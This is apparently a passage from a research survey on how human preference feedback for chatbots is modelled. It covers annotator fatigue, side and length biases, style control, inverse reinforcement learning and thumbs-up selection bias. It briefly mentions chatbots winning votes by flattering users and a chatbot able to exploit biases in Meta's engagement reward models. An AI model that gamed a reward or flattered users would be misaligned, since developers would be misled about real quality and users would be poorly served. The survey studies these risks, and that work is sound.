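Economists who run long surveys usually model fatigue as a falling scale, meaning that choices become noisier. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, multiply the scores by a number α that can differ for each choice in the series and equals 1 for the first. The log-odds that A beats B are then

α(*a* − *b*).

Xing's model of attention has a similar multiplier, but it depends on the pair rather than on when the pair appears, as it does here. The table shows how win rates change as the scale falls.

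| Score gap | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 62% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 73% | 62% |

A falling scale never makes the worse answer win a majority. If each annotator sees the pairs in a different random order, fatigue affects all pairs about equally and the ranking stays the same. Fatigue does more harm if everyone judges code in the morning and poems in the afternoon. The reward model would then learn smaller gaps for poems, and because training responds to the size of the gaps, the chatbot would improve less at poetry.

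Tired people may also fall back on a default, such as the answer on the left. This adds a constant to the log-odds of the left answer. With a score gap of 1.0 and a constant of 0.5, they choose the better answer 82% of the time when it is on the left and 62% when it is on the right. The average is 72%, close to the 73% expected without the habit, so randomizing the sides removes most of the problem.

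The worst case is a tired annotator who switches to a simpler rule. Suppose response A is more accurate and response B is longer. For a fresh annotator, accuracy adds 1.2 to A's log-odds and length subtracts 0.4, so the annotator chooses A 69% of the time. For a tired annotator who has almost stopped checking facts but still notices length, accuracy adds only 0.2 and length still subtracts 0.4, so the annotator chooses A 45% of the time. To detect this change, an analyst has to estimate the weight of each attribute separately for early and late choices.

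### Long surveys and long ballots

Much of the worry about fatigue goes back to one survey that Bradley and Daly analysed in 1994, in which people made up to 16 choices and the scale fell significantly as they went on. Hess and colleagues looked for the same decline in nine samples from five other surveys, covering more than 7,000 people in Britain, Denmark, Australia and the United States. Respondents made 8 to 16 choices about travel, such as whether to pay a toll for a faster lane, and each saw the questions in a random order.

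The scale showed no clear downward trend in any of the samples. In several it rose, as it would if people were learning the task. Allowing for changes in scale left the estimated value of travel time almost unchanged. But the attribute weights shifted, and in several samples people became more sensitive to costs or tolls as the survey went on. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may have been discovering what they cared about, but acknowledge that concentrating on a few attributes could also be a sign of fatigue.

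Other surveys gave mixed results. Hess and colleagues' review of earlier work describes one with 96 choices, in which answers became more consistent at first and then less so. In Savage and Waldman's *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments* (2008), a survey about high-speed internet service, the quality of answers declined over the series among people who responded online but not among those who responded by post. Responding online can't be the whole explanation, because some of Hess and colleagues' respondents were online too. Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024) reports fatigue in three stress tests of 32 choices each, but with only limited practical consequences.

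Voters seem to fall back on defaults as they tire of making decisions. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) compared voters who saw the same contest at different points on the ballot because some places had more local issues to decide. Voters who had already made more decisions were more likely to abstain, keep the status quo or pick the first candidate listed. The researchers estimate that without this fatigue, abstentions would have been 8% lower and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

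The travel surveys don't tell a developer much about an eight-hour shift of reading chatbot answers, because they asked people to weigh a few numbers at most 16 times. The annotators in Anthropic's early dataset averaged about 2,400 conversations each. Public voting sites are closer to the surveys in how many comparisons each person makes. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), about 60% of the people who compared answers in the company's chat application did so three times or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 comparisons made 95% of all comparisons. Fatigue is therefore mainly a concern with paid annotators.

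### Fatigue among annotators

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, ran an experiment with 917 paid annotators that is relevant to both fatigue and screen design. The annotators each labelled up to 50 tweets for whether they contained offensive language and whether they contained hate speech. The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts, all covering the same 3,000 tweets.

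| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

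In the last two layouts, annotators went through all their tweets twice, and they used each label less often when it came in the second round. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that label came first and 54.4% when it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second batch. But annotators had also seen every tweet before, and may have found them less shocking the second time. Order had some effect even without fatigue. When the two questions about a tweet came one after the other, annotators still found hate speech slightly less often if that question came second.

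Putting both labels on one screen made a larger difference, lowering the share of tweets labeled offensive by about seven percentage points compared with using two screens per tweet. The classifier trained on the one-screen labels was also less accurate at detecting offensive language. Its balanced accuracy on labels from all five layouts was 77%, compared with 79% to 80% for the classifiers trained on the other layouts.

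Speed is an unreliable sign of fatigue. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that labelling times fell over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session, which could mean that people were learning or taking less care. The researchers used only each annotator's first 50 tweets, partly because an earlier analysis had found possible signs of fatigue later on.

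These studies concern labels for single texts. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people who compare chatbot answers under sustained stress may come to prefer different answers, perhaps more emotionally validating ones. They give a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no measurements of annotators. They note that most public evidence about strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and less from ranking answers.

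If the same pressure pushed many annotators in the same direction for months, pooling their votes would not remove the change. Checking whether they agree with each other would not reveal it, since they would have shifted together. Public datasets often include time stamps but rarely record breaks, workload or what an annotator had read earlier.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour among annotators who made binary choices, 0.06 among those who used a five-point scale, and 0.03 among those who used sliders to show support and opposition. But each group had only five people, so one careless annotator could have produced the difference. Du also doesn't define "quality" or give margins of error, so these figures are no basis for estimating fatigue or choosing a format.

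No study appears to have measured how the quality of chatbot comparisons changes over a session. A developer could do so by showing some pairs twice on different days, either early in both sessions or late in both. Suppose fresh annotators pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, and so repeat their choice 68% of the time. If fatigue halved the scale, they would pick the favourite 67% of the time and repeat their choice 56% of the time. About 235 early repeats and 235 late ones would give an 80% chance of detecting this drop, if the repeats were independent. The two answers should also swap sides the second time, because otherwise an annotator who had started clicking left every time would look perfectly consistent.

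### Left or right

People who compare chatbot answers show little overall preference for one side. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes, excluding ties, from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. The chatbot listed first won 49.94% of them, with a margin of error of about 0.26 percentage points. But the paper describes the dataset as balanced by construction, so this is weaker evidence if the order in the data doesn't match the order on the screen. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also found that people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time.

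Language models used as judges do favour one position, though not always the same one. In that study, all three judges favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested twelve judges in several languages, found that they more often favoured the first. When shown the same two answers in both orders, the judges chose whichever came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%.

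The human result is a little surprising given Hess and colleagues' surveys. Danish travellers who weren't commuters chose the left option so often in their first question that travel time had no detectable influence on their choice. The habit faded quickly, but many visitors to public voting sites cast only a few votes, so they should be especially prone to it. Perhaps two different texts give people more basis for choosing than two abstract combinations of time and cost.

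An even average can also hide individual habits. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts made aesthetic judgements, option A's win rate ranged from 52.8% for one annotator to 70.0% for another. The spread might reflect differences in taste as well as a habit of picking the first option.

A covariate works well for correcting a preference for one side of the screen. Scale AI's formula includes a constant that can capture any general advantage of one side. If the platform chooses sides at random, neither side gets better answers on average, so the constant can't absorb real differences in quality. With enough votes from each annotator, a developer could also estimate a separate constant for each person.

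### Length and formatting

Longer answers win more often. Huang, Wang and colleagues report a large effect in *RSI Arena* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents trained chatbots and visitors then compared the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. On Scale AI's platform, answers won 67% of comparisons when they were 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative, and 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.)

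Arena's remedy, called style control, adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it in 2024, and it has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025. If *z* is the difference in length, the log-odds that A beats B become

*a* − *b* + γ*z*,

where γ measures how much length matters. Headers, lists and bold text have similar terms. To calculate *z*, Arena divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum and then standardises the result. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.02 before standardising, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a ratio of 0.33.

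The table compares Arena's coefficients with those from the two rounds of voting in RSI Arena, with 95% intervals where available.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
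| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

With a coefficient of 0.249, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even match. The same formula fits all three sets of votes, but the coefficients seem to differ between them. Lists mattered far more in RSI Arena than on Arena, and bold text mattered in only one of RSI Arena's two rounds, though the intervals are wide, so these differences could be due to chance.

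Long answers tend to contain more of everything else, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one feature. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 27% when they considered bold text alone. The figure fell to 19% after they allowed for other formatting and to 11% after they added length and features of the language. An 11% increase in the odds turns an even match into about a 53% chance of winning.

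Adjusting for style can still change a ranking considerably. When all of these features were included, 36 of Compar:IA's 116 chatbots moved by at least ten places. In RSI Arena's first round, NVIDIA's own chatbot led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161 without style control. With style control, they were about level, at 1,094 and 1,095.

They were also level after style control in the second round. But when the researchers ran 65 extra contests between them, NVIDIA's chatbot won 39 and lost 18. These results don't necessarily conflict. Some of the extra contests involved web search, which the ratings exclude. Style control also estimates what people would choose if both answers had the same style, while the voters saw the answers in their original styles.

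### Is style a bias or part of the answer?

Adjusting for style improves a measure of quality only if style sways voters without making answers better. Because every chatbot has its own score, the coefficient for length depends largely on battles in which the difference in length is unusual for that pair of chatbots. One answer might be unusually long compared with the other because it is padded, or because the other chatbot answered only half the question. In the second case, the model attributes the effect of completeness to length. Li and colleagues warned that their analysis was observational and could not separate these cases.

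Some evidence suggests that length partly measures completeness. On Compar:IA, a difference of one standard deviation in length raised the odds of winning by 45% among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones. In RSI Arena, one agent trained a chatbot whose typical answer was 61 tokens long. After receiving the votes, the agent trained it further, and the typical answer grew to 508 tokens. The chatbot's rating deficit against NVIDIA's chatbot shrank from 207 points to 35, even after style control. Other changes in training may have helped, but the longer answers probably also contained more information.

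Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting rankings for formatting makes them agree better with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The adjustment slightly lowered agreement on all seven benchmarks with enough data. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70. These differences could all be due to chance, and capability benchmarks don't measure how easy an answer is to read. Still, there is no reason in these results to treat the adjusted ranking as more accurate. The researchers recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

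Tone raises the same problem. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, possibly because they flattered users. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. Adjusting for tone would take credit away from a chatbot that did as the user asked.

An experiment could isolate the effect of formatting by showing some people an answer with bold text and others the same words without it. Length is harder to vary on its own, because cutting an answer usually removes content, but researchers could add padding. Any correction would apply only to the kind of judge they tested. In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, and language models chose it in 64.9% of the same comparisons. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the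 models chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. A length correction estimated from language models would therefore tend to be too strong for people.

Waiting time is easier to separate from the text. Scale AI found that people favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. The company includes loading time as a covariate, which makes sense if the goal is to rank the text alone. But slow chatbots may also write better answers because they spend longer reasoning.

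### Ratings, comparisons and ties

Asking for ratings instead of comparisons can change what people pay attention to. When Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to explain their judgements, those who had rated answers mostly described what was good about each one, while those who had compared answers wrote more about the differences, for example that one sounded "a bit unnatural". The explanations were similar for short, simple answers. This evidence comes from a handful of examples, but it suggests that some conflicts between ratings and comparisons arise because people apply different criteria, so an analyst can't remove these conflicts by adjusting the scores.

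Differences in how people use a scale are easier to correct. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their share of ratings that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. If everyone rated the same items, an analyst could subtract each person's average and divide by the spread of their ratings. Annotators agreed somewhat more with the consensus when they made comparisons, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 for their rankings and 0.71 to 0.87 for their ratings. But comparisons alone don't show whether both options were good or both were bad.

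The buttons on the screen also affect the result. Suppose 40% of people prefer answer A, 30% prefer answer B and 30% have no preference. If the screen has a tie button and the developer discards ties, A gets 57% of the remaining votes. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for each answer, A gets 55%. Without a tie button, A could get from 40% to 70%, depending on what the people with no preference choose. If more than two thirds of them pick B, perhaps because it is longer, B wins.

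Lambert notes that a scale with an even number of points forces a choice, while an odd number allows a tie. Designers also differ over what a tie means. Scale AI offers "both good" and "both bad" but no neutral option, and its formula counts either as a tie. In RSI Arena's first round, 12% of the accepted votes were ties and 10% were "both are bad", and the rating formula treated the two alike. Treating them alike is reasonable for ranking chatbots, but it discards the information Chen and colleagues used to see that visitors were becoming harder to satisfy.

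People also differ in how readily they call a tie. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* called ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. A model like Davidson's could include a separate tendency to tie for each annotator, but it couldn't distinguish ties where the annotator saw no difference from ties where they had stopped looking for one.

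### What the question asks

A developer who asks only which answer is better leaves annotators to decide how much accuracy should count. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall scores reflected factual errors much less than refusals to answer. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors scored higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

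One remedy is to ask about accuracy separately. In *Style Over Substance*, this significantly improved language models' judgements, particularly on factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' judgements. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* suggests one reason. When the researchers paired answers with the wrong prompts, annotators found more factual errors and contradictions, even though a mismatched prompt doesn't make an answer less factual. A bad overall impression seems to have lowered the specific ratings. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable annotators might partly solve this.

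When every annotator gets the same question, a developer can't estimate how its wording affected the votes. The developer could randomly ask some annotators which answer they prefer and others which has fewer mistakes. Comparing the two groups would show how much the wording matters, but averaging their votes together would answer neither question.

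## Do models of human choice fit demonstrations?

In a demonstration, a person does a task instead of answering a question, but inferring their goal from their actions still requires a choice model. Researchers usually assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they are more likely to take better actions but don't always do so. In a small test, predictions based on this assumption were badly wrong about which of several routes people would take. The assumption can also lead researchers to mistake a systematic error for a preference.

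### From actions to a goal

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible, given a reward function that assigns a number to each thing that might happen. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this inverse method with behaviour cloning, which copies the actions without working out what they are for. A robot that has inferred the goal may perform better in a new place where the old actions no longer work.

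The observer begins with a candidate reward function and calculates the value of each available action, including the rewards it makes possible later. The Boltzmann formula turns these values into probabilities. The observer then multiplies the probabilities of the actions the person took to measure how well the candidate explains the behaviour, and looks for the candidate with the highest product.

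*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student has underestimated the work, a mistake psychologists call the planning fallacy.

This could mislead an observer. Suppose meeting the deadline is worth 5 units to a student and two free weeks are worth 1. The student thinks the chance of finishing on time is 95% if they start early and 90% if they start two weeks later. The real chances are 90% and 20%. To the student, starting late is worth 0.90 × 5 + 1 = 5.5 and starting early is worth 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. With β at 1, the gap of 0.75 means the student starts late 68% of the time.

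An observer who knows the real chances, and assumes that the student knows them too, has to find a value *v* for the deadline that produces the same gap:

(0.20*v* + 1) − 0.90*v* = 0.75.

The solution is about 0.36, a fourteenth of the true value. Watching the student write more papers would only make the observer more certain of this estimate. An assistant that relied on it would recommend starting late, although starting early is worth 4.5 to the student and starting late only 2.

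### Learning the mistakes as well

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that the observer can't separate the student's goal from the student's mistakes using behaviour alone, even with unlimited data. Someone who perfectly pursues a goal acts exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal and gets every decision backwards.

Shah and colleagues therefore added assumptions. Both of their methods assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. One also assumes that people are close to optimal, while the other uses some tasks where the goal is already known. They tested both methods on simulated people moving around a grid, some of whom were short-sighted or overconfident. They measured how much of the available reward a planner could collect using the inferred goal.

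Assuming perfect choices gave 67% on average, and assuming Boltzmann-rational choices gave 80%. Learning how people plan gave 86% without known goals and 90% with them. But the learning methods needed a neural network that could only approximate planning. When the simulated person made no mistakes, these methods collected about 87%, while an exact calculation with the right model collected 98%. The loss from approximation was therefore about as large as the gain from the more flexible model.

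Mistakes can also be useful to an observer who understands them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers merging into traffic, each with one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically whichever function they had, so watching them revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour provided about half of the information needed to tell the four functions apart.

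That benefit depends on knowing that the drivers are short-sighted. When Chan and colleagues wrongly treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the resulting inferences could be worse than making none. In many cases, it was enough to know the kind of bias without its exact strength. In the student's case, an observer could avoid much of the error by knowing only that people underestimate how long work takes.

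How close does the model have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof changes a person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, which is unlikely in practice. With smoother behaviour, the expected squared error in the reward is at most

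(2/*c*) × the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real and assumed behaviour.

The number *c* measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. Improving the model lowers the limit on the reward error. But when a person's behaviour hardly depends on the goal, *c* is small and the formula allows very large errors. This is the case with the student, who sees almost no difference between the chances of finishing on time. Hong and colleagues report that small model errors did not cause large reward errors in simulations, or with a bias they derived from real people's demonstrations.

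Researchers still use the Boltzmann assumption. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, uses simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrators to prepare its method. Good results with such demonstrators can't show whether the assumption fits people. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that a model's features inevitably miss things the expert cared about.

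### Similar routes

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested the assumption on people choosing a route around an obstacle. One group saw two equally short routes, one on each side, and 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. If each route keeps the same weight, the Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left falls to

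0.475 / (0.475 + 3 × 0.525) = 23%.

In fact, 41% of the second group went left. This is the red and blue bus problem again, but with routes. Bobu and colleagues' alternative, LESS, divides each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are. It predicted 47.5%, which was closer, but the second group had only 37 people, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points.

Robot arm movements make the problem harder because there are infinitely many of them and most have close neighbours. Twelve people guided an arm carrying a coffee mug, and in one task they tried to keep it away from a laptop. Nobody knew their true reward functions, so Bobu and colleagues checked only whether the inferred goal stayed the same when the sample of alternative movements changed. With one demonstration and up to 100 alternatives, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model in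 the laptop task. When the researchers combined all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Consistent results can still be wrong, so this part of the study doesn't settle which model is better.

### Comparing sequences of actions

Developers can also show people two short sequences of actions and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry formula then requires a score for each sequence, and researchers have proposed several. These researchers define the value of a position as the most reward someone could still expect to collect from it.

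- **Partial return:** the sum of the rewards within the sequence.
- **Change in expected return:** the partial return plus the value of the final position, minus the value of the starting position.
- **Regret:** how much worse each action was than the best one available, on average over what might have happened, added up over the sequence. Lower regret is better.

A simplified version of the driving game in Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues' *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows how they differ. A van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin, which disappears once collected, and gains 50 for reaching the destination. It starts six moves away, so its position is worth 50 − 6 = 44. It can also spend one move entering a tunnel. Half the time it comes out four moves from the destination, and half the time it hits a sheep, loses 50 points and the game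 ends. Entering the tunnel is therefore worth −1 + 0.5 × 46 − 0.5 × 50 = −3, which is 47 less than driving on.

| Three moves | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the destination | −3 | −3 + 47 − 44 = 0 | 0 |
| Away from the destination, collecting a coin | −2 | −2 + 41 − 44 = −5 | 5 |
| Through the tunnel with good luck, then towards the destination | −3 | −3 + 48 − 44 = 1 | 47 |

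The partial return model predicts that people will prefer the coin, the change in expected return model predicts that they will prefer the lucky trip through the tunnel, and the regret model predicts that they will prefer driving straight to the destination. If nothing in the game depends on chance, regret is the change in expected return with the sign reversed, so those two models make the same predictions.

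In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compared partial return and regret in a game without chance. They taught people the rewards as amounts of money, and so knew the true reward function. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret.

The regret model fitted better, but neither fitted closely. A model that always gave the chosen path a 57% chance would have a loss of about 0.57. The game made the best route hard to find, so people couldn't always have recognised the path with less regret. Both models led to near-optimal driving when there was a lot of data, but the regret model did so more often when there was less.

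Another weakness of partial return is that people's choices between equally long paths can't reveal a reward that is wrong by the same amount on every move. Adding 2 points to every move, for example, leaves the difference between any two such paths unchanged. But each move then gains a point instead of losing one, so the best plan is to drive around forever.

The distinction has mattered little for chatbots so far. Annotators usually compare single answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that treating an answer as one step largely removes the differences between the models. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that the usual way of training chatbots can follow from either partial return or regret. The difference would matter more if annotators compared parts of a long conversation. A good clarifying question might have a low partial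 return because it hasn't helped the user yet, even though it puts the conversation in a better position.

### Changing people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people chose so that their choices would fit a model. In the first experiment, people saw each path's partial return or regret but weren't told to use it. In the second, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the others were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

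The table gives the share of choices that a noise-free version of the intended model predicted correctly. It includes a follow-up in which people trained on the delivery game and then judged paths in a space game with different rewards.

| Intervention | Intended model | People, intervention and control | Control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
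| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

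Showing people the numbers had large effects, but developers can't do this in practice because they don't know the true rewards. Training people also worked within one game. Rewording the question moved people's choices significantly towards the partial return model but not towards the regret model.

Another follow-up used tunnels and had ten people per group. Neither new wording significantly moved people towards its intended model. The question meant to encourage judging by change in expected return ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") moved them towards judging by regret instead.

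Training on partial return carried over to the space game, but training on regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), people who had learned regret rated staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those who had learned partial return. They also rated their ability to calculate the quantity they had learned lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0 on a scale where 7 meant "very good".

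These ratings fit the explanation but don't establish it. A rating of 2.4 still means people found it fairly easy to focus. Untrained people's choices in the space game already matched regret 72.9% of the time, close to the 75.4% that training had achieved in the delivery game, so there may have been little room for improvement, as the researchers also mention. Testing people on the second game after a day's rest would help separate the two explanations.

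The groups in the training experiment were also very small. Each group had ten people who together made about 500 choices, and the significance tests treated those choices as independent. The researchers replaced people who failed a check of understanding or attention, which removed nine of 19 people in both the control and partial-return groups, but only one of 11 in the regret group. Regret training may have helped people understand the game, but the uneven losses also make the groups harder to compare.

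### Better measurement or a different preference?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express a preference without changing the underlying reward function. This is a reasonable description of their games, since everyone learned the same rewards. A developer who defines "helpful" before asking annotators about it does something similar.

But the training experiment did more than give people a definition. People trained on partial return had to say which path had the highest "score so far", and were told not to favour a van that looked likely to do better later. Their answers show that people can add up a score when asked, but not that they naturally prefer paths with higher scores. On a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), they rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for people who had learned the regret rule.

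Choices that fit the model better didn't always produce a better reward function either. In the delivery game, people trained on partial return followed that model much more closely than the control group, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the weakness described above, that partial return can leave the true reward undetermined. Untrained people's choices included information about the future that the training had removed.

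In chatbot feedback, nobody knows the true reward function, so a developer couldn't easily tell whether training annotators had clarified their preferences or replaced them with the developer's rule. The developer could check by training one chatbot on feedback from trained annotators and another on feedback from untrained ones, then letting people who had never seen the rule use both. If they preferred the first chatbot, the annotator training would have been useful. That still wouldn't be evidence that the choice model describes people, because the developer had taught the annotators to follow it.

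### Written demonstrations

When annotators write answers for a chatbot to imitate, the developer doesn't need to infer a reward function. Training raises the probability that the chatbot assigns to each word of the answer, given the words before it. This is a form of behaviour cloning. It assumes that the answers are worth copying, but it doesn't assume any particular formula for how the annotators chose their words.

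The difference matters when writers make mistakes. Suppose 90% of writers answer a question correctly and 10% make the same error. A chatbot that copies them perfectly also makes the error 10% of the time. If the developer instead treats the answers as Boltzmann-rational choices, the correct answer gets the higher score. Doubling β then raises the odds of a correct answer from 9:1 to 81:1, which cuts the error rate to about 1%.

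But if 60% of writers share an outdated belief, the wrong answer gets the higher score, and doubling β raises the error rate to 69%, whereas imitation would leave it at 60%. Inferring a goal therefore amplifies mistakes that most writers make, although it can correct those made by a minority.

Writers also follow guidelines. If the guidelines require them to recommend a doctor whenever someone asks about medicine, their answers reflect the developer's policy and may show nothing about what they themselves want from a chatbot. A writer may also give a short answer because time is running out, or a clumsy one because they can't write better. An analyst who treated each answer as a free choice among all possible texts would mistake these limits for preferences. When a chatbot is trained to imitate the answers, it doesn't matter whether the writer agrees with the guidelines, as long as the developer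 wants the chatbot to follow them.

People may also behave differently when they know that a machine will learn from them. *Showing versus Doing* distinguishes doing a task from demonstrating it to teach someone else. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. An annotator may write a very polite answer to show how a chatbot should behave, even if they would prefer a blunter one themselves.

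## Do the models fit feedback logs from deployed chatbots?

Most people use a released chatbot to get something, such as a recipe or working code, rather than to teach it, and only a few report whether they got what they wanted. Companies have huge logs of this behaviour, but the logs seldom contain the comparisons that most choice models describe. Researchers can still use the logs to test whether a model fitted to annotators' choices predicts what users do. Meta's published results on this are mixed.

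### One answer and a few thumbs

An annotator who compares two answers sees both options and is asked a clear question. A chatbot user normally sees one answer. The user's alternatives might be to rephrase the request, search the web or give up, but nobody records which of these the user considered. The user isn't asked a clear question either, so a thumbs-up could mean that the answer was correct or only that the user was grateful for the effort.

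Most users press neither button. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed systems. The chance that an answer gets a thumbs-up is

P(thumbs-up) = P(user responds) × P(user approves, given a response),

and the second factor describes only the people who responded.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and satisfies 80% of its users. If 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users rate the answer, only 44% of the ratings are positive. After an update, the chatbot satisfies 70% of users but ends every answer with a friendly goodbye, which leads 5% of satisfied users to rate the answer.

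| Version | Satisfied users | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Thumbs up and down | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 2% | 10% | 160 and 200 | 44% |
| Update | 70% | 5% | 10% | 350 and 300 | 54% |

The update looks ten points better, although it is ten points worse.

Write *q* for the share of satisfied users and κ for how many times likelier dissatisfied users are to respond. The odds of a thumbs-up against a thumbs-down are then

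(*q* / (1 − *q*)) / κ.

For the original chatbot, this is 4 divided by 5, or 0.8. If κ stays the same, the log-odds for every version are too low by the same amount, log κ, so the differences between versions are still correct. A developer can therefore compare versions even if angry users respond far more often than happy ones. The comparison fails when κ changes, as it does here from 5 to 2.

### Meta's social chatbots

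*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained fifteen successive versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement and measured it in two ways, neither of which shows whether the conversations benefited users. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engaged with the product at all, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who did.

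The main reward came from a Bradley-Terry model trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. The researchers also trained models on the logs to predict what users would do after a reply, such as write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. In a small study, the continuation and thumbs-up models largely agreed with the annotator-trained model on which versions were better. This suggests that annotators' judgments of what is engaging apply at least roughly to real users.

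But the agreement was in averages over whole versions, while training depends on differences between individual replies. Nie and colleagues judged the user models unsuitable for direct optimisation because a chatbot could exploit four biases in them.

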